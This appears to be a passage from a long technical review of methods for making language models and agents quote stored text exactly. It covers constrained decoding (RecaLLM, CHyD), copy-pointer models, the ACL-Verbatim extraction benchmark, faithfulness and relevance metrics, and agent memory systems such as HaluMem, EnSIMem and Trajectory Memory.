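Whitecross and Rahimi developed RecaLLM after finding that models get worse at looking things up once they have started to reason, a problem they call "lost in thought". In their test, the prompt contained a long list of numbered keys, each with a random ten-character value. The direct version named the key to look up, while the other gave a math problem whose answer was the key, which the model had to solve first.

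A follow-up experiment tested whether the models had simply lost track of the key. For each model and length, the researchers took 200 examples in which the model had solved the problem. They cut off its output where it first tried to look up the value, restated the correct key, and supplied the start of the entry exactly as it appeared in the list. The model only had to continue with the value. These are the percentages of correct values for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

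| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after reasoning | Key and start of entry supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| ProLong-8B | 79.5 | 7.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |

Even with this help, every model did much worse than in a direct lookup. At 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama produced the right value 7.9% of the time with the help, compared with 25.5% in a direct lookup.

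Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the models mostly fail at copying, not at identifying what to look up. In their example, Qwen3-8B correctly identified the key as 2880 but gave the value as "aNdVypRo8F". It gave the same value when they supplied "2880," as the start of the entry. The real value is completely different, so the model seems to have failed to return to the right row rather than miscopied a character or two. A decoding constraint would let a quotation that began with "2880," continue only with text that follows "2880," somewhere in the source.

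These are all small open models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the leading ones. But an agent usually reasons before it needs something from its history, and a test in which the model copies immediately would miss this problem.

### Recall spans and their reward

RecaLLM adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, one to open a quotation and one to close it. The text between them is a recall span. The model reasons without the constraint until it needs a passage from its context. It then opens a span, copies the passage under the constraint, closes the span and continues reasoning immediately after the copied text.

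The source for a recall span includes the prompt and everything the model wrote before the span. If the model had already written QX7-918 in its reasoning, it could later "recall" that string, and the constraint would allow it. RecaLLM therefore guarantees that a span occurs in the context, but not that it occurs in the stored log. To guarantee that too, a developer would have to limit the source to the log.

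Whitecross and Rahimi first trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on about 1,600 examples of reasoning that GPT-5.2 had rewritten to include recall spans. They instructed GPT-5.2 to make every span specific enough to identify its subject, so that it quoted a key with its value instead of the value alone. This is also a good rule for an agent's log, because a quotation that starts with unique text can continue from only one place.

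The next stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training favors those that score well. The 20,000 practice questions covered ten kinds of task, with prompts of at most 10,000 tokens. Each response's score depended on its format, its answer and whether the spans contained the right evidence.

To score the evidence, a program compares character positions. If a gold passage (one known to contain the evidence) and a recall span share *o* characters of the source, their overlap score is

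F1 = 2*o* / (length of the passage + length of the span).

Suppose the gold passage occupies characters 100 to 200 and the model copies characters 150 to 200. The overlap is 50 characters, so the score is 2 × 50 / (100 + 50), or 0.67. Each task has a threshold at which the model gets full credit. The threshold is 0.4 for questions that need several passages, where this span would get full credit, and 0.9 for lookups, where it would get 0.74 of the credit. The threshold keeps the model from copying whole passages just to raise its score. A separate penalty discourages opening too many spans.

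This calculation needs exact copies. If a single character is wrong, the program can't locate the span in the source by exact search, and the model would get no credit for having found the right passage. Approximate matching could recover some of these cases but would make the score less reliable. Even an exact copy is a problem if its text occurs twice in the source, because the formula assumes one position.

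The total reward is

*R* = 0.2 × format + 0.4 × average + 0.4 × geometric mean,

where the average and the geometric mean are both taken over the answer score and the evidence score, and a small constant keeps the geometric mean from dropping to zero when only one of them is zero. A well-formatted response with perfect evidence and a wrong answer scores about 0.44, as does one with a perfect answer and no evidence. Getting both right scores 1. This pushes the model to find the evidence and use it, while still giving it something to learn from when it manages only one.

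### How much the constraint contributes

On a task that requires solving a math problem and then looking up a value, the Qwen version scored 97.6% at 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 23.0% for the original model. At 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, it scored 86.3%, compared with 7.5%. But this was one of the ten kinds of task the Qwen version was trained on, and the original model didn't have that training.

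Whitecross and Rahimi also trained a version without the constraint and another without the reward for finding evidence. These scores average over all prompt lengths:

| Task | Full RecaLLM | No constraint | No evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 96.7 | 89.5 | 94.8 |
| Lookup after reasoning | 92.8 | 72.1 | 88.6 |
| Questions needing one passage | 63.4 | 69.5 | 53.8 |
| Questions needing several passages | 62.2 | 70.2 | 54.8 |
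| Average over ten tasks | 71.3 | 69.4 | 65.5 |

Most of the improvement on lookups after reasoning came from training. The version without the constraint reached 72.1%, and the constraint added 20.7 points. It helped most when the answer was an arbitrary string, as booking references and error codes are. On ordinary questions, the model did better when it could write its evidence freely. The researchers didn't train a version on the same questions without recall spans, so the experiment doesn't show how much the spans contributed.

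On RULER, a benchmark of mostly artificial tasks on long texts, the Qwen version's average rose from 81.8 to 92.8. It reached 92.0 without the constraint, so forcing exact copying contributed little to that gain. On HELMET, a broader benchmark, the constraint raised the score for recalling exact items from 87.7 to 96.2 but lowered the score for question answering over retrieved passages from 78.3 to 69.4. The practice tasks showed the same division.

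The constraint also applies only when the model opens a span. At 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, the Llama version opened spans less often, and its accuracy dropped as it went back to recalling from its context unaided. The spans are part of the reasoning, so the model still writes the final answer without the constraint. By then the value is only a short distance back in the text, and the lookup scores suggest this is usually close enough to copy correctly.

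### CHyD and Extraction Faithfulness Accuracy

CHyD needs no extra training. Signé and colleagues, some of whom work at Airbus Protect, designed it for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where a procedure has to match the certified manual. A prompt with one or two examples tells the model to put quotations in square brackets. After the model writes an opening bracket, the program allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the supplied documents. A closing bracket returns the model to free writing. The model can't end its answer inside a quotation, and if a passage runs out, the program closes the bracket.

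To measure the result, the researchers define Extraction Faithfulness Accuracy (EFA). If an evaluation produces *N* quotations,

EFA = (number of quotations that occur word for word in the supplied documents) / *N*.

This is retrieval faithfulness applied to quotations. They compared CHyD with SEMQA, an earlier method in which the model also puts quotations in brackets but writes them freely:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B: free / CHyD | Mistral-Nemo: free / CHyD | Qwen3-4B: free / CHyD |
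|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (medical) | 0.736 / 0.999 | 0.628 / 0.981 | 0.964 / 1.000 |
| MESAQA (medical) | 0.795 / 1.000 | 0.371 / 0.992 | 0.624 / 1.000 |
| QuoteSum (general) | 0.867 / 1.000 | 0.793 / 0.984 | 0.939 / 0.998 |
| Aeronautics, right passage only | 0.962 / 1.000 | 0.763 / 0.983 | 0.958 / 1.000 |
| Aeronautics, with four other passages | 0.933 / 0.999 | 0.747 / 0.986 | 0.941 / 1.000 |

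CHyD scored between 0.981 and 1.000, while free quotation scored as low as 0.371. That low score came from one model on one medical dataset, MESAQA, although Signé and colleagues describe accuracy as dropping below 40% in technical domains. On the aeronautics questions, which are closer to the intended use, free quotation scored 0.747 to 0.962. MESAQA may be unusually hard because its documents are by far the longest of the four datasets and its reference answers are paraphrases, which could encourage a model to paraphrase inside the brackets too.

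The three models are also small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so these figures probably overstate how often a leading model would misquote.

A high EFA doesn't mean the quotations are useful. NEST, a method that copies text mainly to generate answers faster, averaged an EFA of 0.990 with Qwen3. In one of its answers, the bracketed quotations include "be", "of experience" and "change", but not "anyone", which was the answer to the question. On average, its quotations exactly matched the reference answer 5% of the time, compared with 33% for both CHyD and free quotation.

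CHyD did not consistently choose better evidence than free quotation. With Mistral-Nemo on MedMCQA, the share of quotations that exactly matched the reference rose from 30.9% with free quotation to 41.5% with CHyD, but the sources in that dataset are answer options averaging about five tokens. On the aeronautics questions with four irrelevant passages added, the share fell from 29.9% to 26.0%.

Signé and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the way models divide text into tokens. A model sometimes writes the bracket and the first letter of the quotation as one token, such as a bracket joined to a capital S. The program switches to extraction mode only when the bracket is its own token, so in these cases the model writes the quotation freely. The result looks like any other quotation in the answer, but a program could catch it by searching the documents for each quotation afterwards.

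The researchers suggest dedicated tokens for opening and closing quotations, like RecaLLM's. An agent would probably need them, because agents constantly write code and structured data that contain square brackets, and under CHyD's rule each opening bracket would start a quotation.

The constraint had little effect on fluency. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, changed on average by about 1 point out of 100 or less for each model, and rose slightly with Mistral-Nemo. Answers took longer, at 6.0 to 6.6 seconds on MESAQA, compared with 1.6 to 2.5 for free quotation.

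Signé and colleagues say that the delay grows with the number of quotations, but it also appears to grow with the length of the documents. Adding four passages to the aeronautics questions increased CHyD's time from under a second to more than four seconds, while free quotation took about 0.2 seconds longer. This may be because CHyD builds an index of every possible continuation in the documents for each question.

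Constrained decoding doesn't have to cause this delay. RecaLLM keeps a list of places that match the text copied so far and shortens it after each token, using a separate processor thread while the model is computing. Whitecross and Rahimi describe the added time as negligible. The list usually becomes short after a few tokens, though it would stay long in a repetitive log.

### Copying without a guarantee

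Changing the model itself can also make it better at copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a second output component that points at earlier positions in the context. The component gives each position a weight and adds up the weights of positions that hold the same token. The probability of the next token *v* is then a mixture,

*p*(*v*) = (1 − λ) *p*_vocab(*v*) + λ *p*_copy(*v*),

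where *p*_vocab is the ordinary prediction over the whole vocabulary, *p*_copy is the result of pointing, and the model sets λ, between 0 and 1, at each step.

Suppose the model has written "QX7-" and λ is 0.9. If the pointing component gives 0.6 to 91 and 0.4 to 19, and the ordinary prediction gives them 0.5 and 0.3, their final probabilities are 0.59 and 0.39. The remaining 0.02 goes to tokens that may not belong in either reference. Even with λ at 1, the component chooses a position separately for each token, so it could join pieces of different segments into a string that occurs nowhere in the log. A hard constraint rules out both these joined strings and tokens that belong in neither reference.

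Godey and Artzi trained models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters from scratch. In one test, a model had to find a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of filler text. Adding the pointing component raised the accuracy of an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model from 49.7% to 54.8%. For a version whose main network can look back only 256 tokens at each layer, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 99.4%, because the pointing component reaches the whole context. The component increased computation by about 3%. As with the 2D-RoPE position scheme, it has to be part of the model's training, and nobody has yet tested it in a large model.

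### Constrained copying and index selection compared

The compute required depends most on the length of the passage. A model copying under a constraint still has to generate every token of a long passage, which an index avoids. For a booking reference inside a very long tool result, constrained copying may take less compute overall, because the model can quote just the reference, whereas an index returns the whole segment, which the agent then has to read. Constrained copying also doesn't require the log to be divided in sensible places.

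Index selection works with any model that can output a number, but constrained copying requires control over the model's token probabilities at every step, which a text-only chat interface doesn't provide. Štulc and Drchal (2026) point out in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* that the widely used tools for enforcing a fixed output format don't solve this, because a format set in advance can't require the output to repeat the input. When they asked models for labeled passages with a short quotation to locate each one, 8.5% of the quotations didn't occur in the input, compared with 9.2% when the format was enforced. A fixed format can, however, restrict a model to the indices 1 to 6. A developer using a closed model can also search the log for each quotation and reject any that are missing, but the model then has to try again.

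Both RecaLLM and CHyD need the source in the prompt. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) and *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) apply the constraint to a whole collection of documents, using a compressed index that finds every possible continuation of a string. In RICHES, the computation per step doesn't depend on the size of the collection. This could work for a log too large for the context window, but the model would be quoting text that wasn't in its context. After "reference QX7-", the constraint would make the model complete a real reference, but possibly one from another journey.

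Repeated text, which Wen and colleagues found difficult even for leading models, is also a problem for constrained copying. The constraint tracks every place in the source that matches the text copied so far but leaves the choice between them to the model. In a log with ninety-nine successful checks and one failure, a quotation that starts with the wording common to every line can therefore end with either result. The constraint would have prevented the overlong copies that Guo and colleagues observed, because it allows no run of a letter longer than the one in the source, but the model could still stop too early.

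Semin and colleagues measured this with their own constrained method, LogitMatch, which allows a model to list only passages that occur in the input. The task was to find the occurrences of a repeated phrase that had certain words before or after them. Llama-3.3-70B scored about the same with free quotation (48.5 out of 100) as with LogitMatch (47.4). LogitMatch's score rose to 86.3 when the model also had to state which occurrence it meant, in effect giving an index.

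Štulc and Drchal remove the ambiguity by making the model copy the entire input from the beginning and put tags around the passages it selects. A program tracks the model's position in the input, so each tag marks a specific occurrence. The output matched the input in all but 0.022% of 255,312 runs, and the constraint didn't measurably slow generation. But copying the whole input took 3.6 times as many tokens as listing quotations on legal passages. On four of the six datasets, models also chose passages less accurately than when they listed quotations freely.

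A system could also combine the two methods. The model would first choose segment 6 by number, and the program would then let it copy only from that segment. After "reference QX7-", the only token allowed would be 91, and the agent would get the reference without the rest of the segment.

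## ACL-Verbatim: measuring exactness apart from relevance

*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models choose which passages to quote. Its system answers questions about more than 100,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, a public library of computational linguistics research, using only passages from those papers. The design guarantees exact quotations, but the model with the best overall score found fewer than half of the words that the researchers had marked as relevant.

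### From a question to a quotation

ACL-Verbatim uses VerbatimRAG, an open-source question-answering framework. A program converts each PDF to text and splits it along section boundaries into chunks of up to 5,000 characters. It adds the section titles to each chunk to help the search, then indexes the chunks for keyword and similarity search. When someone asks a question, the search returns the best-matching chunks, and an extractor picks out the parts that help answer it. The program inserts those parts into a template to form the answer.

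The extractor can be a language model that writes out the relevant passages. A program then checks each passage, as shown in the framework's source code in KR Labs' *verbatim_core API Reference*. The program removes any spaces at the ends of the passage and searches the chunk for the exact string that remains. If the string isn't there, the program discards the passage and prints a warning, so the reader never sees a miscopied passage. RecaLLM and CHyD instead prevent miscopying while the model is writing.

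The extractor can also be a classifier, a small model that scores each token in the chunk for relevance and writes nothing. In KR Labs' *Verbatim-RAG Extractor*, a program joins neighboring tokens that score above a threshold and returns the text of each stretch with its start and end positions. This is locate-then-transcribe retrieval with character positions instead of segment numbers. Semin and colleagues found that models count positions unreliably, but here the program works them out from the selected tokens.

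In the ACL-Verbatim experiments, the program also dropped stretches shorter than 10 characters and merged those separated by 20 characters or fewer. These rules remove stray fragments, but they could remove a short answer too. "QX7-91B" has seven characters, so the program would drop it unless the classifier had also marked some of the words around it.

As with Anthropic's Citations feature, the quotation matches the converted text, not necessarily the PDF. The conversion replaces figures and some formulas with a note that something is missing, so the system can't quote them.

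The template can also introduce errors. A developer can supply a fixed one, but by default a language model writes a new one for each question, such as "The system achieved:" followed by a slot for the quotation. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used the method on hospital records and warned that the template text could contain inaccuracies. Their task also limited answers to 75 words, so they had a model shorten longer ones, and some answers were no longer purely quotations. In one example, the shortened version omits that the patient went to the operating room immediately.

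### Twenty queries and 78 gold spans

To build a benchmark, Recski and colleagues had a language model write questions about randomly chosen chunks and then turn them into short search queries. They ran the 906 queries through the search and kept the top five chunks for each, which gave them 4,530 pairs of query and chunk. Annotators from among the paper's authors labeled only the first 20 queries, or 100 pairs. For each pair, they decided whether the chunk was relevant and, if it was, highlighted the text that best answered the query. They judged the chunk relevant in 47 of the 100 pairs and highlighted 78 stretches of text, called gold spans.

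One of the queries was "parsing merge predicate sequence equivalence conditions". The model had based it on a 1991 paper about an algorithm for analyzing sentences, but the search missed that paper and returned chunks from four others, all about similar algorithms and using the right vocabulary. The annotators had to work through each chunk before deciding that only two were relevant. They highlighted a single sentence in one, 92 characters out of about 4,700, and 76% of the text in the other.

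The benchmark tests only what an extractor selects from the chunks the search has found, so it doesn't count the missing 1991 paper as an error. Even a perfect extractor couldn't return text from that paper to a reader who needed it.

### Measuring partial overlap

An extractor may find the right sentence but start a word too early. Measures that require identical boundaries would score this as a complete failure, so Recski and colleagues mainly compare words. Word-level precision is the share of extracted words that lie inside gold spans. Word-level recall is the share of words in gold spans that the extractor found. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as

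F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

ACL-Verbatim also uses two measures that count spans instead of words. Containment at a threshold *t* is the share of extracted spans with at least a fraction *t* of their length inside gold text. Coverage at *t* is the share of gold spans of which the extractor found at least a fraction *t*.

They illustrate the differences with a passage of 100 characters. The annotators have marked the first 45 and the last 45 as separate gold spans, and the extractor returns all 100 as one span:

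| Measure | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall with identical boundaries | 0 and 0 | The extracted span matches neither gold span |
| Word-level precision | 0.9 | About 90% of the extracted text is gold |
| Word-level recall | 1.0 | The extractor found all the gold text |
| Containment at 0.8 | 1.0 | More than 80% of the extracted span is gold |
| Containment at 1.0 | 0 | The extracted span includes 10 other characters |
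| Coverage at 1.0 | 1.0 | The extractor found both gold spans completely |

*Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses the name "word-level F1", but for a measure that reduces each quotation to an unordered set of lowercase words and ignores where the words came from. In a repetitive log, quoting the wrong line could score almost as well as quoting the right one.

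### A small classifier and larger language models

Recski and colleagues trained a classifier with 150 million parameters on about 21,000 pairs of query and chunk that the language model Qwen 3.6 35B had labeled. They compared it with several language models, using either a default prompt or one that asked for whole paragraphs. They also tested Provence and Zilliz Semantic Highlight, two existing models that trim or highlight retrieved text. These are some of the results, in percent:

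| Extractor | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 | Containment at 0.8 | Coverage at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 31.5 | 37.2 |
| GLM-5, default prompt | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 | 54.3 | 34.6 |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, paragraph prompt | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Mistral Small, paragraph prompt | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 33.6 | 65.4 |
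| Provence | 27.6 | 45.7 | 34.4 | 22.8 | 21.8 |
| Zilliz Semantic Highlight | 47.0 | 22.1 | 30.1 | 35.5 | 9.0 |

The classifier had the highest F1, ahead of even Qwen, which had labeled its training data. Its advantage was in precision, partly because it more often returned nothing. It extracted no text from 60 of the 100 chunks, compared with 35 for Mistral with the paragraph prompt. Since 53 chunks were irrelevant, the classifier must have missed at least 7 relevant chunks entirely, and Mistral must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant ones.

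One query was for the number of training examples left after downsampling (discarding some of a dataset's examples) in research on detecting hate speech. The search found a detailed description of a hate-speech dataset that didn't mention downsampling. The classifier correctly returned nothing, but four of the other extractors quoted passages on related topics, including tables of dataset sizes. Readers would find this mistake hard to notice because the quotations were real text from a paper on the right subject.

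The best extractor depends on which errors matter most. OCR-Memory favors retrieving too much over too little, and someone with that preference might choose Mistral with the paragraph prompt, which found 73% of the gold words, although about two thirds of what it returned was irrelevant. GLM-5 did much better than the classifier on containment. Containment gives every span equal weight, so this could happen if the classifier's longer spans were mostly right and its shorter ones mostly wrong.

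Selection was also difficult in the earlier work on hospital records. When Kovács and colleagues compared the sentences their system cited with those that annotators considered essential, precision was 48.1% and recall was 56.8%.

KR Labs trained a second classifier on a wider range of text and tested it on output from coding tools, such as error reports and failed tests, which is the test material most like an agent's log. They report a word-level F1 of 58.8% on this output, compared with 24.2% for Zilliz and 18.0% for Provence. The training data included such output, so the classifier may do worse on logs from unfamiliar tools.

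### How much weight the scores can bear

The benchmark is too small to rank the best extractors reliably. The 100 pairs come from only 20 queries, so one unusual query affects five pairs. Each gold span accounts for 1.3 percentage points of coverage, and at the 0.8 threshold the classifier covered just two more spans than GLM-5 (29 versus 27).

Recski and colleagues also chose the classifier's threshold, 0.2, using the same 100 pairs. Its F1 was 53.6% at that threshold but 49.3% at 0.5, only 0.6 points above GLM-5. They chose between two prompts for some of the language models, but tested GLM-5 with only one. The classifier's lead might therefore shrink on new queries.

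The gold spans are also partly a matter of opinion. Recski and colleagues acknowledge that judging the parsing query reliably might require an expert in parsing algorithms. The difficulty of the task limited how well they could measure agreement between annotators. Without that figure, we can't tell how close 53.6% is to what a careful human reader would score.

People who agree on the answer can still disagree about how much text to highlight. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer, 1981, refers only to "the reef" and goes on to list threats to it. Under their guidelines, annotators leave out the threats and include an earlier clause that names the reef. If an annotator highlighted just that sentence instead, the same extractor would get a different score.

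Under another ACL-Verbatim rule, annotators highlighted a relevant table's caption, so an extractor that returned the row with the answer would lose precision. The paragraph prompt mentioned captions, but the default prompt didn't.

These problems make the relevance figures uncertain, but they don't affect the measurement of exactness, because a program can check whether a quotation matches its source without anyone deciding what a good answer would be.

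### Scoring the two properties on the train log

The same separation of exactness from relevance works for any system that retrieves stored text. Suppose the traveler asks, "Which references has this trip had?" The complete answer is QX7-19B and QX7-91B, so the needed segments are 3 and 6. One system fetches segments 2, 3 and 5 by index. Another generates the text of segments 3 and 6 but writes QX7-918 instead of QX7-91B.

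Someone first has to label the needed segments, preferably before seeing what the systems return. The evaluator then traces each returned passage to a segment, using the index if the text was fetched. If the text was generated, a program can find the segment that needs the fewest character changes to match the passage. If even the closest segment is very different, the program treats the passage as invented.

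Let *n* be the number of returned passages, *A* the set of segments they came from, and *G* the set of needed segments. If each passage comes from a different segment, the scores are

faithfulness = exact copies / *n*,

recall = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|,

precision = |*A* ∩ *G*| / *n*,

where |*A* ∩ *G*| is the number of needed segments among those returned. For the traveler's question, this gives:

| System | Faithfulness | Recall | Precision |
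|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches segments 2, 3 and 5 | 3/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Generates segments 3 and 6, with one wrong character | 1/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| The same generated text, if only exact copies can be traced | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row shows why the tracing step has to tolerate small errors. Otherwise, the wrong character in segment 6 would also count as a retrieval error.

Tolerant matching works best on whole segments, because short pieces may not contain enough text to identify their source. If a model returned only "reference QX7-99B", it would be one character away from both real references. The program couldn't determine which one the model was copying, and should mark the passage as ambiguous instead of picking one.

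### What a combined score hides

A single score, such as the share of needed segments returned exactly, would be 1/2 for both systems. Both returned segment 3 correctly, but the first missed segment 6 and the second garbled it.

Final-answer accuracy can hide the difference too. If each agent reports all the references it received, the first gives QX7-19B and the second gives QX7-19B and QX7-918. Each answer contains one of the two correct references. But the first agent copied perfectly and needs better selection, while the second selected correctly and could fix its error by fetching the text by index. For the traveler, the first answer is incomplete and the second includes a reference that doesn't exist.

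An agent can also answer correctly when retrieval fails, perhaps because the reference is still in its context window. Success on a task therefore doesn't show whether the retriever chose the right evidence, so Li and colleagues tested OCR-Memory's retriever directly. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compares the same model's answers to each question with and without retrieved memories. A language model then judges whether the memories improved the answer, made it worse or had no effect, and how many of them were relevant.

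That study separates wrong answers into retrieval failures, where the agent didn't receive enough information, and utilization failures, where it received at least one relevant memory. It has no category for copying errors. If a judge accepted the garbled version of segment 6 as relevant, the wrong answer would count as a utilization failure, even though the agent had repeated exactly what the memory system gave it. A separate faithfulness check would identify the garbled text as the cause.

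### When an exact comparison is too strict

Exact matching also penalizes differences that don't matter. Suppose the log has a line break between "seat 14C," and "reference QX7-19B", and a model writes a space there instead. The passage counts as unfaithful even though the seat and reference are correct. Replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones has the same effect.

In VerbatimRAG, such a difference lowers recall instead of faithfulness. The program removes spaces only at the ends of a passage, so a changed line break in the middle makes it discard the whole quotation. The quotations it keeps are still exact copies. Recski and colleagues don't report how many quotations their language models lost this way, so some of the missing recall may come from copying errors rather than poor selection. The classifier can't lose text this way because it doesn't generate any. The framework may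 since have become more tolerant, since KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG* lists an approximate-matching library among its software requirements.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by treating any run of spaces and line breaks as a single space, and all styles of quotation mark as the same, before comparing the texts. This isn't safe for every kind of text. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line can change what a program does, so it makes sense to report the strict score alongside the tolerant one.

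Another option is to grade the match. *Alignment and Spans*, the documentation for a text-extraction library, distinguishes exact matches, matches of only the opening words, and approximate matches. But its "exact" category ignores capitalization, so it would accept "qx7-91b" for "QX7-91B". That is harmless in most prose but could matter in a password or file name.

### When faithfulness is guaranteed

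Faithfulness is useful for comparing systems that generate text, as Signé and colleagues did with Extraction Faithfulness Accuracy, but it can't distinguish between systems that all copy from storage. Every quotation that passes VerbatimRAG's check is exact, yet word-level F1 in ACL-Verbatim ranged from 30.1% to 53.6%. A program that answered every question about the train log with segment 1 would also be perfectly faithful. OCR-Memory's 100% likewise follows from copying, unlike the 84.3% for its text-generating variant.

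The check is still useful for catching software bugs. *Alignment and Spans* gives an example in which the stored positions count bytes but a program counts characters. The program returns "u lait" instead of "au lait" without an error message. Searching the source for the returned string wouldn't reveal the bug, because "u lait" is also in the source, so the test has to compare the returned text with the text at the intended position.

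## Text memories that return the original record

A faithfulness check needs the original text, but many agent memory systems never search it. They have a language model extract facts from each conversation as it arrives, then search those facts to answer later questions. Several text-only systems from 2026 instead keep the full record and use anything a model writes about it mainly to find the right passage.

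### Errors that enter when a model writes the memory

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests memories of the first kind one stage at a time. The extraction task measures whether a system stores the facts it should after each session. The updating task measures whether it replaces a stored fact when the user reports a change. In the question-answering task, GPT-4o answers from the 20 stored memories that the system ranks as most relevant. GPT-4o also grades all three tasks.

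The conversations are synthetic. The shorter version of the benchmark has 14,948 labeled facts, 3,467 questions and 20 invented users with about 160,000 tokens of dialogue each. Human reviewers checked 700 of its sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct. The longer version has the same facts and questions, but the researchers padded each user's history to about a million tokens with unrelated material such as mathematics problems.

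In each cell below, the first percentage is for the shorter version and the second for the longer one:

| System | Needed facts stored | Stored memories that were accurate | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 / 3.2 | 60.9 / 46.0 | 25.5 / 1.5 | 53.0 / 28.1 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3 / 2.2 | 61.9 / 41.3 | 24.5 / 1.5 | 54.7 / 32.4 |
| Memobase | 14.6 / 6.2 | 32.3 / 25.6 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 35.3 / 33.6 |
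| MemOS | 74.1 / 81.9 | 59.6 / 43.8 | 62.1 / 65.3 | 67.2 / 64.4 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 / 53.0 | 60.8 / 29.7 | 16.4 / 17.0 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3 / 37.4 | 55.5 / 50.2 |

Zep has no extraction scores because its interface can't list everything it stored from a session. Several of the researchers also developed MemOS, which has the best scores for updating and answering.

Most of the damage came from leaving facts out. Stored memories that corresponded to a labeled fact were accurate 82% to 92% of the time. Fewer than 2% of updates were wrong, but 34% to 99% were never made, often because the system hadn't stored the earlier fact. Even a good search of the memory can't retrieve these missing facts later.

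The systems also stored things that the user never said. The researchers had the assistant in the dialogue "remember" false details that the user never confirmed. In one example, the assistant congratulates the user on the support of two friends, Linda and Mark. The user replies that they were Linda and Joseph, but the system still stores Mark. In the shorter version, the systems kept out between 45% and 81% of these false details.

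Chen and colleagues didn't include a system that stores the raw conversation, so their results show where rewriting goes wrong but not whether keeping the original would produce better answers.

### EnSIMem: a model writes the address

A language model writes the records that EnSIMem uses to find the original turns. For the train log, it might record a trip to Leeds with the departure time 08:10 and the reference QX7-91B, linked to segment 6. To answer a question, the model first lists the evidence it needs, such as the trip's reference. A program looks for records with matching fields, and similarity search helps when the wording differs. The program then copies the original turns of each matching episode into the prompt, with their speakers and times.

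If the model garbled the reference when it wrote the record, the link would still lead to segment 6 and the program would return QX7-91B. The mistake could only affect the search, for example if the traveler asked about QX7-91B by name. The train log would probably count as one episode, since all six segments concern the same trip. The agent would then receive the old booking, the new one, and the notice showing which is current.

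Original wording is especially useful when its meaning depends on when it was said. One LoCoMo question asks when Melanie read a certain book. In a conversation from July 2023, she says she read it "last year". EnSIMem returned the remark with its date, and the answering model worked out that she read it in 2022. Memora, which stores a mixture of abstractions and details, replied that its memories didn't mention her reading the book. Meng and colleagues chose this case because EnSIMem got it right and Memora didn't, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it matters.

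Across LoCoMo, EnSIMem answered 90.6% of questions correctly, compared with 86.3% for Memora. The researchers then changed one part of EnSIMem at a time on a fixed subset of the questions:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 96.59% |
| Whole sessions instead of episodes | 94.32% |
| Single turns instead of episodes | 90.91% |
| Very broad property names | 90.91% |
| Similarity search over episodes instead of matching records | 86.36% |
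| Only the top episode for every question | 52.27% |

These percentages are consistent with a subset of 88 questions, where each answer is worth 1.1 points. If so, the difference between episodes and whole sessions would be two questions, and the advantage of matching records over similarity search would be nine. Every version gives the answering model original text rather than summaries of the same episodes, so the experiment shows that the addresses help but doesn't measure the value of exact wording.

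Using the addresses also takes time. EnSIMem took 14.4 seconds per question, including 10.3 seconds for the model to plan what to look for. Memora took 5.7 seconds in total.

### TM: a rule chooses the address

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, avoid model calls both when storing text and when retrieving it. Their system, Trajectory Memory (TM), keeps every step of an agent's work, with the action in one field and the resulting observation in another. An address *r* = (*i*, *f*, [*u*, *v*)) gives the step *i*, the field *f*, and a range of characters that starts at *u* and stops just before *v*. If *A* is the archive, the text at that address is

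text(*r*) = *A*[*i*, *f*][*u* : *v*].

If segment 6 of the train log were step 6 and its text were an observation, the address (6, observation, [50, 57)) would return exactly "QX7-91B". Such an address is far more precise than a segment number, and it works because a program, not a model, calculates the positions.

The program selects text by a fixed rule. It starts with any steps the question names and the steps that share the most words with the question, then adds other steps, nearest first, until it has filled 26,000 tokens. It shows the selected text in its original order and marks what it left out. It also cuts long fields to 4,000 characters near a starting step and 1,200 elsewhere. The remaining text is exact, but the program may have left out a detail the agent needs.

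Yang and colleagues tested TM on AMA-Bench, which has 2,496 questions about 208 records of agents at work. Qwen3-32B scored 69.8% with TM and 65.0% when given as much of the history as would fit. On a diagnostic subset with five answering models, TM scored 9 to 15 points higher when the history was too long to fit, and between 2 points lower and 6 points higher when it fitted.

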